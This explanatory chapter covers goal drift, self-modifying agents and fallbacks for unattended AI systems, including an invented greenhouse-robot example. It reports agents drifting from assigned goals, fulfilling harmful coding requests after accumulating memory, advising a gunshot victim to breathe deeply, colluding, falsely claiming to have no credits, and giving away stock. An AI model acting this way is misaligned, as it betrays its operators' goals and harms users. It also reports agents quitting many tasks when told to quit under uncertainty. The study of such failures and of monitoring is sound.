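Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated stock market. The agent manages an invented firm's portfolio, and each step is one quarter of trading. Its system prompt tells it either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal can't be spent on the other.

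In the baseline runs, the agent has only its goal and the market. In the pressure runs, which last 30 quarters, it also reads news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages contain arguments for the other goal but no instructions to adopt it. If the agent shifts towards that goal, it starts receiving approving news. In a third setting, the system prompt instructs the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards its emissions goal, and to switch back once the fund reaches a certain size. The fourth setting adds pressure after the switch.

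The main score compares the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in a baseline run, φ_b, with the share in a test run, φ_e:

drift = φ_b − φ_e if φ_e < φ_b, and 0 otherwise

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure gets a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues calculated this score for 20 random seeds and averaged the results. The score is zero when the agent invests more in the right stocks under pressure than in the baseline run, so chance alone can make the average positive. An agent that invested 10 percentage points more than its baseline in half of the runs and 10 points less in the other half would average 0.05 without drifting.

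The four models tested in 2025, all now superseded, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

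Returning from a temporary goal was harder, even with the strong prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including those that began with 64 quarters of the temporary goal. In the hardest conditions, however, it kept a few stocks it should have sold. A second score, which measured this failure to sell, was consistently higher than the score for purchases.

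### Copying the record

Agents may drift because the system prompt loses influence as it gets further back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one word fragment. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. An agent that simply copied its earlier replies would produce nonsense and buy nothing. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again.

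This suggests that the agents were matching the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but the explanation fits the other results. When an agent with a strong prompt is under pressure, its first purchases are usually right, so copying them keeps it pursuing its goal. After a temporary goal, an agent's earlier purchases are ones it now has to stop making.

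A greenhouse robot with a long memory might have a similar problem. If it watered the south bench every day from June to November, its memory would contain about 180 examples of doing so, all of them correct at the time.

### Newer agents and inherited drift

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-market test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio afresh at each step:

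drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

A fund with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Unlike the cumulative score, this score returns to zero if the agent fully corrects its portfolio. The newer models' scores stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations, over 30 quarters of pressure to pursue goals other than profit.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, giving them its transcript and the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure, generally moved the portfolio further in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude, which write out intermediate steps before acting, mostly identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.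 When the transcript instead contained 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero within ten quarters.

Some of this may reflect misunderstanding or a lack of skill rather than a change of goal. After the temporary phase, many agents invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, including money already invested. But when they left that requirement out in the takeover test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully, which suggests that it had misunderstood the instruction. An agent that names the right goal and buys the right stocks could also fail to sell the wrong ones because it lacks skill.

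Another experiment gives clearer evidence about goals. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions but left its own transcript in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too. An operator who changes an agent's instructions may therefore also have to clear its history.

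How often a model followed the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it at the start of a run did not predict whether the model would resist drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt in this test more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. In this task, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. A perfect score still meant making some of them wait behind healthier insured patients, because a drift score measures adherence to the assigned goal, whether or not that goal is good.

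### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

In the stock-market tests, the agents' context grew, but they did not choose what to keep in it. Other agents summarize their experience into notes, write tools for later use or retrain their own weights. Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when such changes lead to unintended harmful behaviour.

For their main test of memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and distill strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful software, with those strategies in its context. Before it had accumulated any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of such requests and fulfilled 0.6%. Afterwards it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. When reminded to treat the memories only as references and decide independently, it fulfilled 13.1%, still far more than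 the original 0.6%.

The agent's goal may not have changed. It may still have been pursuing its main task, writing working code, while giving less weight to a restriction. It is also unclear from the comparison whether the content of the strategies mattered or just the presence of more text about coding.

A second experiment links the content of memory to behaviour more directly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Top models followed the highly rated but harmful habit in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven ever did.

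Goal drift can be sudden. In a simulated service job of 100 rounds, an agent behaved stably until about round 60, when its rate of unsafe responses jumped, so a check at round 50 would have found no problem. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

Changes to tools and weights also caused failures. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that can identify patients. When models trained themselves on coding tasks they had written, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised the score of one of these models only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

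Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, report that these risks persisted in later models and that reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. But in their results, interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe.

### When experience rewards a departure

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies how rewards recorded in an agent's context can override its training. The agent's weights stay fixed, and after each round the program adds the agent's decision and the resulting reward to the next prompt.

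In the first experiment, an agent solves maths problems with or without a coding tool. It loses 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earns 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy one.

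Han and colleagues gave the agents easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at the start and 17.2% after five rounds. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while its performance on easy ones hardly changed.

The agent saved about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers, so it earned less reward on these problems. Han and colleagues describe this process as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but it looks more like a loss of skill, caused by a bad habit carried over from easy problems, than a new goal.

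In their second experiment, agents could profit by departing from the trained behaviour. Eight agents decide simultaneously whether to collude. If enough do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%; otherwise, each colluder loses 20%. The others' capital doesn't change. With a threshold of four colluders, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. But early successes encouraged more agents to join in, and the rates climbed over the three rounds. When the same agents needed six or eight colluders to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

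Training held up better in a bargaining game in which agents had to push a shared number up or down, depending on their assigned side. Over six rounds, the untrained version of Qwen3-4B broke its role increasingly often. A version trained to stay in its role broke it consistently less often than the untrained one.

### Comparing an agent with its unmodified twin

An agent that misbehaves after modifying itself might have misbehaved without the modification, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) pairs each self-modifying agent with a copy that cannot modify itself. The benchmark has 48 task sequences for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each sequence starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the self-modifying agent may rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory procedures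 or its tools. The researchers then switch off self-modification and give both agents five safety tests.

The self-modifying agents failed 316 of the 720 tests in the final set, and their unmodified copies failed none. An automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the modified agent failed and the unmodified one was safe. The zero is therefore largely due to this selection, and the results don't estimate how often such failures occur.

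Das and colleagues also report the results for every candidate test the search tried. The modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unmodified ones failed 833 (24%). Only the modified agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unmodified one failed in 242. Both therefore failed in 591 cases, which account for more than half of the modified agents' failures. Self-modification clearly increased failures in these tests, but looking only at the modified agents would overstate its effect.

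The agents also became more capable, with the share of tasks completed on the final tests rising from 35.7% to 47.2%, so an operator who tracked completed tasks would have seen steady improvement. Some failures came directly from useful changes. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, although hiding them had been the default.

### Runs that last for weeks

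Most of these experiments simulate long use in a few dozen steps, but the company Emergence AI let its agents run for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents that could keep diaries, vote on laws, trade and commit crimes. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

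All ten agents survived in the town run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no recorded crimes. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence and arson spread, and every agent died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but failed to coordinate, and they died too. All the Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, although they committed crimes throughout. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

A model can behave very differently from other models without drifting over time. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated almost in a straight line, so the agents offended at a fairly constant rate and may have behaved much the same on the last day as in the first week.

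Akkil and colleagues see drift mainly in the mixed town, where agents behaved differently from those in single-model towns. Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in the Grok-only town. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%, but that was only three crimes in 8,168 actions. The figures come from one representative run of each town, and they make no causal claims about the models. Still, the Grok result suggests that placing an agent with other models can improve its conduct as well as worsen it.

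The crime count also left out a good deal. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents falsely claiming to have no credits when they asked for some, more than in any other town.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a real office vending business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers repeatedly talked it into lower prices and free goods. It eventually set prices to zero, bought a live fish among other things, and ran out of money. The paper also classifies 56 of the 695 reported AI incidents in its collection as accumulated behavioural drift, and 13 of those 56 involved highly autonomous agents. The collection depends on what people chose to report, so it can't show how common drift is.

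*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that over long runs task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These projections come from 847 simulated workflows and depend on assumptions about how agents behave, so they provide no evidence about how fast a deployed agent drifts. They may help an operator decide what to monitor, such as changes in tool use.

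### A log that fits two explanations

The account of the vending agent's three weeks fits both goal drift and goal misgeneralization. The agent may have begun with the right goal and lost it as concessions accumulated in its record, which would be goal drift. Or it may have had a slightly different goal all along, such as pleasing whoever was talking to it, which conflicted with profit only once customers started to haggle. That would be goal misgeneralization, in which new conditions expose a goal that was wrong from the start.

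The same ambiguity could arise in the greenhouse. Suppose the designers let a language-model agent choose which bench the robot waters. They instruct the agent in its system prompt to water dry plants, and the agent saves a note each day. The following log is invented.

| Week | Where the dry plants are | Bench the agent chooses | Note it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | South bench | South | Leaves on south bench recovered |
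| 14 | South bench | South | Starting with south bench works well |
| 26 | North bench, next to a new heater | South | Followed the usual routine |

If this is drift, six months of successful notes turned a sensible choice into a fixed routine. If it is misgeneralization, the agent was already following the south window in week 2, and nobody could tell because the dry plants were there.

A replay test can separate the two explanations. The designers recreate the week 26 situation in a simulator and give it to copies of the agent with the same weights and system prompt. Some copies have the accumulated notes and others start with a fresh context. A language model's choices can vary from run to run, so the designers need to repeat each condition. The table gives invented results for 20 runs of each.

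| Chooses north with fresh context | Chooses north with accumulated notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | Goal drift: the history causes the failure |
| 2 | 2 | Goal misgeneralization, if the agent passes a separate check of competence |
| 11 | 2 | Some of each |
| 19 | 18 | The replay has not reproduced the failure |

The designers should remove only the record of past choices and their results from the fresh context, and keep any facts the task requires. If the notes record that the north pump is broken, a copy without that fact might choose the north bench out of ignorance. The designers should also run a third group with notes of equal length about watering both benches. If those copies choose correctly, the drift was caused by the content of the history rather than its length.

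If an agent also rewrites its tools or weights, the designers need to restore the original versions one at a time. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't do this with their pairs, because the two copies differ in everything the agent changed during the earlier tasks. Shao and colleagues' 40 cases are closer to a replay, because each model received the same request with and without a history.

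A frozen policy never really changes its goal. The weights that choose the south bench after 25 weeks of notes are the same ones it had in week 2, so the tendency to follow a long record was there from the start, and the long record is just another distinguishing situation. Drift in a frozen agent is therefore also a flaw in its training. But the two diagnoses lead to different predictions and repairs. An agent that has drifted should choose the north bench again once somebody clears its notes, whereas one that has always followed the window will keep watering the south bench until the designers retrain it.

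If nobody can reach the agent after launch, its designers have to test it for goal drift beforehand, using long histories generated in the simulator. These should include successes under conditions that no longer hold and mistakes made by a weaker agent, since some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested drifted only when they were shown such mistakes.

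## Setting the length of an unattended run and the fallback

A policy that passes every test before launch still needs an end date for its first unattended run and a rule for what the machine does if something goes wrong before then. Reliability engineers have a standard calculation for the date, which works tolerably well for pumps and motors but can be badly misleading when applied to a policy's goals.

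### How much testing a safe year requires

The simplest model, which also underlies the estimate for takeovers at Yokkaichi, assumes that a machine is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. Let λ be this hazard, the expected number of failures per hour. The machine survives a short time dt with probability 1 − λ·dt, and multiplying these probabilities over t hours gives its chance of surviving to time t:

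S(t) = exp(−λt)

A machine with hazard λ has probability exp(−λn) of running for n test hours without failing. This probability is below 5% whenever λ is above about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. After n hours with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that λ is at most about 3/n.

Suppose the greenhouse designers will accept a 1% chance of failure in a year of 8,760 hours. They need

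λ ≤ −ln(0.99)/8,760 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Showing that the failure rate is below λ per hour takes 3/λ failure-free hours, which here is about 2.6 million, or some 300 machine-years. The requirement is just as strict per decision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) expresses the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a run as the product of the chances at each step. For that product to be 0.99 over 525,600 decisions, the chance of failure per decision can be only about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸.

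Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this much testing is infeasible for life-critical software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the problem for autonomous vehicles, where demonstrating reliability through failure-free driving alone may also require an infeasible number of miles. More risk is tolerable in a greenhouse. If the designers accept a 10% risk, they need about 28 machine-years of testing, which a manufacturer with a few dozen robots could collect.

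Another option is to approve a short run and then extend it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. A new type might have made only about 1,000 test flights, far too few to support a claim about the tens of millions it may eventually make. The certifier can instead ask for confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying, and use that experience to judge the next six.

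The 3/n rule allows only short extensions, though. At a 1% risk, a failure-free record supports a further run about 1/300 as long, so a robot that has worked for a year without failure could run for another 29 hours. At a 10% risk, it could run for another 13 days. The combined record of a hundred such robots would support another 122 days for each at a 1% risk, provided that their failures are independent and the next 122 days resemble the past year.

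### What simulated hours can add

With enough computers, a simulator could produce 2.6 million hours fairly quickly. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show why these hours can't simply replace real ones. They split the difference between a simulated and a real estimate of the failure rate into

(θ̂_sim − θ_sim) + (θ_sim − θ_real) + (θ_real − θ̂_real)

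where θ is a true rate and θ̂ an estimate of it. More simulated hours shrink the leftmost term, and more real hours shrink the rightmost. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which stays the same until somebody improves the simulator.

In one worked example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, its near-miss rate rises to 2.9% and it passes. Even with unlimited simulation, the road estimate would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

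This check is weak when failures are rare, because five hundred real scenarios will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none will seem to match. For example, a greenhouse simulator that doesn't model heaters could run for 300 machine-years and never show the robot driving past a dry plant on the north bench.

Simulated hours are more useful for finding out what a policy does in situations that seldom arise. Zhao and colleagues divide operation into kinds of situation and write the overall failure rate as

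θ = Σ_i p_i · θ_i

where p_i is how often kind i occurs and θ_i is how often the policy fails in it. If the designers split their trials evenly among ten kinds, the heater greenhouse gets 10% of the trials even if it makes up only 1% of real operation. The trials then give a good estimate of θ_i, but the designers still need real data for p_i. Without it they can't tell which failures matter. Zhao and colleagues mention a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

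### How a wrong goal breaks the calculation

The frequencies p_i can change during a run. Suppose the robot has learned the south-window goal, and its greenhouse gradually becomes less like the simulator as people add heaters, tall plants shade the southern pots and pipes begin to leak. At launch, 1% of cases are distinguishing situations, and this share rises by 5 percentage points a month. Each one costs 0.8 of the return. After t months the expected loss is

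loss(t) = 0.8 × (0.01 + 0.05t)

(In the notation of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, α is near zero, C is about 0.8, and β now grows during deployment.)

| Time | Distinguishing situations | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1% | 0.008 |
| Average over first month | 3.5% | 0.028 |
| Month 6 | 31% | 0.248 |
| Month 12 | 61% | 0.488 |

A month's trial could easily miss this. If the robot makes one watering round a day, the first month contains about one distinguishing round on average and has roughly a one in three chance of containing none. An operator could also attribute the first month's loss of 0.028 to a few sick plants. Anyone who assumed that the loss would stay at that level would underestimate the year's average of 0.248 by a factor of nine.

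Engineers can handle a hazard that rises with time by replacing λt with the total hazard accumulated so far. This works for pumps because manufacturers have run many of them until they wore out. But the hazard from a wrong goal depends on when the surroundings change, and hours of operation before the change give no information about when it will happen.

There is another difference. A pump may fail at any moment, while a frozen policy either has the wrong goal from the start or doesn't. Let q be the probability that training produced the intended goal, and let Λ(t) be the expected number of distinguishing situations by time t. If a policy with the wrong goal fails whenever it meets one, then

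P(no goal failure by t) = q + (1 − q) · exp(−Λ(t))

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* applies the same idea to programs. Confidence that a program has no faults sets a lower limit on its chance of running without failure, however long it runs. Here that limit is q. With q = 0.9, the chance of no goal failure is about 0.94 after the first month and falls to 0.90 long before the end of the year.

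So the outcome of a long run depends almost entirely on q. Passing separating trials raises q, but a month of good performance does not if the robot met no distinguishing situations.

### Three hundred robots with one policy

One way to collect 300 machine-years is to run 300 robots for a year. This is reasonable for pumps, which mostly wear out independently, but robots with the same weights also share the same goal. If one drives past a dry northern plant, the others will too in the same situation.

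Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two robots. With ρ = 0.1, 300 robots provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. With ρ = 1 they provide as much as one. Butler and Finelli question whether engineers can assume independent failures even for programs written by separate teams, so there is little hope of it for copies. Correlation also matters when a test reveals failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that engineers need more testing to regain confidence after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones.

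A fleet does provide evidence about the goal if its robots face different situations. One robot in New Zealand, where the midday sun comes from the north, would show more about a south-window goal than another fifty in Berkeley. The designers could also train the robots' policies from different random seeds, but this might not produce different goals. It rarely did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's white-line agents.

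### Ending the run before the first untested break

Since hours of good operation say so little about the goal, the designers can set the end date from a forecast of when the training correlations will fail:

1. List the correlations that a proxy goal could rely on, and what keeps each of them in place.
2. Estimate the earliest plausible date on which each could break, using sun tables, wear measurements and records from similar greenhouses. An average date would be too late about half the time.
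3. Set the simulator to that date, with the season, the wear and the length of memory that the robot will have by then. Run the competence trials and the separating trials.
4. End the run before the earliest break for which the policy has failed the trials or hasn't taken them.

Here is an invented forecast for a robot that starts work on 1 March.

| Correlation in training | What could break it | Earliest date | Trials for that date |
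|---|---|---|---|
| Black pots hold the thirsty species | New delivery of pots | 1 June | Passed |
| Pale soil is dry | New brand of compost | 15 August | Not run |
| Dry plants stand by the south window | Heater on the north wall | 1 October | Passed |
| Only the robot waters | Leaking pipe | 1 December | Failed |

The run should end by 14 August, after five and a half months. If the policy then passes the compost trials, the limit moves to 30 November, and a longer run would require retraining. The designers should also test combinations of the new pots, the new compost and the heater, because the robot may face all three at once by October.

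The forecast has to cover both the greenhouse and the policy. Brown and Young ask whether knowledge of how an agent was trained can predict its behaviour in new environments, and they tested each agent in more than 250. Work like this may eventually help designers guess which cue a policy will follow once two cues no longer coincide, but it can't predict changes to the greenhouse, such as when someone will buy a heater.

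The constant-hazard model is useful again for changes that aren't on the list. If similar greenhouses had two unlisted changes in ten greenhouse-years of records, the rate is about 0.2 a year. The chance of an unlisted change during the run then stays below 10% for −ln(0.9)/0.2 = 0.53 years, a little over six months. Two events are too few for a precise rate, so a cautious designer would choose a shorter run.

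In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work out how far an assessor can still rely on a good record after the season changes. In their numerical example, a vehicle has driven in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and has modest prior confidence in the vehicle in both seasons. The paper calculates the lowest confidence the assessor could have, given these beliefs, that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

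After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little. Even this small gain depends on a reason to think that the new season is no harder, and December is likely to be harder for a watering robot that has only worked in June.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

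For breaks that nobody foresaw, the machine needs a way to detect trouble itself. Most detectors score how unusual each input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some base the score on the policy's uncertainty, as indicated, for instance, by a low probability for its most likely action. Others compare the input with training data. Deep SVDD trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty.

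The threshold is hard to set for a long run. If the designers choose a threshold that 1% of training inputs exceed, a robot making a decision every minute will raise about 14 false alarms a day, even if nothing changes. A threshold that one input in 100,000 exceeds gives about five a year but misses more real changes.

Detectors can also miss a wrong goal when the scene looks familiar. The greenhouse robot has seen dry plants, moist plants, the north bench and the south window thousands of times. Only their arrangement is new in December, and a robot that steers by the window has no reason to be uncertain, because the window hasn't moved.

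*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a fallback in CoinRun in which the agent hands control to an expert policy when a detector raises an alarm. The agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end, and was then run in 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. Triggering the alarm with any of five measures of the agent's uncertainty improved its results, even when it rarely handed over control. But it mostly did so after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came across the misplaced coin.

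Deep SVDD did better than the uncertainty measures, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Asking the expert for help at random moments also clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

Two detectors trained directly on the test levels show how much better a detector could be, though no designer could train one this way before a real deployment. The detector that saw the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The detector that saw only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Both detectors did far better than all the earlier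 methods.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin, so a detector that relies on them can't detect that it has moved. They infer this from behaviour and did not check the features for the coin. Missing features can't explain every such failure, since the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested encoded the requested object and still went for the old one.

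Random requests also did well outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including mazes, games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests outperformed more sophisticated methods in several. Simple uncertainty scores beat Deep SVDD in ten.

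Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to choose a threshold without access to the deployment environment. They train a deliberately weak copy of the policy, use the full policy as the expert, and find the threshold that works best for the pair in the training environment. This was usually a good guide to test performance. However, the copy is weak because it had less training, so for the greenhouse robot the method might tune the detector to detect lost skill rather than a wrong goal. A copy deliberately trained to seek the south window would be a better stand-in for a policy with a wrong goal.

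### Asking a mentor, and how long the mentor must stay

Asking for help can come with a mathematical guarantee if someone is available to answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem much like Chen and colleagues' choice of doors, where no learner can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. That assumption can be that mistakes are recoverable, that the learner already knows what is safe, or that it can get help.

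Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do. The agent asks in situations unlike those it has met before, and otherwise relies on what it has learned. They prove that the agent's total regret compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of decisions T. Over a long enough run, the agent therefore does nearly as well as the mentor per decision and rarely asks for help, even if some mistakes are permanent.

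The proof requires a measure of similarity under which similar situations require similar actions. This condition is hard to satisfy in a greenhouse. Photographs of a dry plant and a moist one may differ in only a few hundred pixels, and a policy that focuses on the window may treat them as identical.

The guarantee also weakens as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With constants dropped, the bound for the greenhouse robot's year is about 20,000 points when n is 1 and about 289,000 when n is 10, which is more than half the points the robot could lose.

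Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent wary of novelty in a different way. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a large negative reward, −L, as possible. After receiving good rewards for a long time, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep producing them, but expects that anything new might bring −L. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

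They prove that the agent will never be the first to bring about an event, before a mentor has done so, if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description therefore doubles the L required. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and it also avoids good novelties, such as doing better than its mentors ever have. The protection is only as good as the mentors themselves.

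Neither result allows the mentor to leave on a fixed date. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the agent also hands over control at random, to learn from its mentors. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With one decision a minute and γ = 0.99, the mentor would still act for 220 minutes for every 80 or so of the agent's at the end of a year, which is almost three-quarters of the time. A practical schedule might require much less of the mentor's time, but an agent that "hardly ever asks in the long run" can take far more than a year to reach that point.

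### When nobody can answer

Nobody can answer a request for help during an unattended run, so the designers have to build the response in before launch. Random requests lose their value because they worked by bringing in an expert. Of the listed assumptions, only prior knowledge of what is safe remains usable. The mentor in Ebtekar and Cohen's design can be a trusted program, so a simple fallback program on the robot could fill that role.

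Spacecraft safe mode is the best-known precedent for a fallback. When onboard software detects a serious fault, such as low power or loss of orientation, the spacecraft typically switches off non-essential equipment, keeps itself powered and at a safe temperature, points an antenna towards Earth and waits. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto, and lost about three days of planned observations. During the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit, however, engineers usually program the spacecraft to continue through faults, because stopping could lose the whole mission.

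Spacecraft safe mode is a good model for a fallback when a policy loses skill, because its triggers are physical readings that a simple program can check. The current-limiting reflex that Javed and colleagues built into their joystick robot is a very small example. But a healthy spacecraft pursuing the wrong goal would not trigger safe mode. Safe mode also gives people time to find a remedy, and an unattended greenhouse may have nobody to look for one.

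Language-model agents can also stop if they are given instructions on when to do so. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and high stakes. Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

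The effect of the stricter instruction varied widely between models. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12% and rose from 1.78 to 2.11, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. All of these models are now out of date, and another language model did the scoring. The tasks were also chosen to be risky, so they don't show how often an agent would abandon ordinary work. A greenhouse agent that had to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm might stop on its first morning. An agent that is confident in the wrong goal may not quit even when it should.

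Stopping is only one possible fallback, and each option has its own cost.

| Fallback | What it can prevent | Cost in the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Further harmful actions | Every plant goes without water, and many die within days in summer |
| Hold a safe state, such as an equal dose for every pot on a fixed timer | Neglect of a whole bench | Cacti get too much and thirsty plants too little; a clogged valve goes unnoticed |
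| Restore a saved memory | Drift and mistaken estimates that built up during the run | The robot forgets true facts, such as a broken north pump; a wrong goal in the weights survives |
| Restrict irreversible actions, such as more than a set dose per pot per day | Drowned plants | The robot can't give extra water in a heatwave, and the cap does nothing for plants it ignores |

For an agent with a long record, restoring a saved memory is the easiest of these fallbacks, and the replay test for drift shows beforehand whether it would help. Resetting adapted weights has a similar limit, since it restores whatever goal the policy had at launch. A restriction works best when the harm comes from something the machine does rather than something it fails to do. For example, limiting how much the robot waters won't make it visit the north bench.

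Whether to use a fallback depends on how likely the policy is to be wrong when an alarm sounds. Let w be that probability. If continuing with a wrong policy loses L_wrong and the fallback loses L_fallback, switching is worthwhile when

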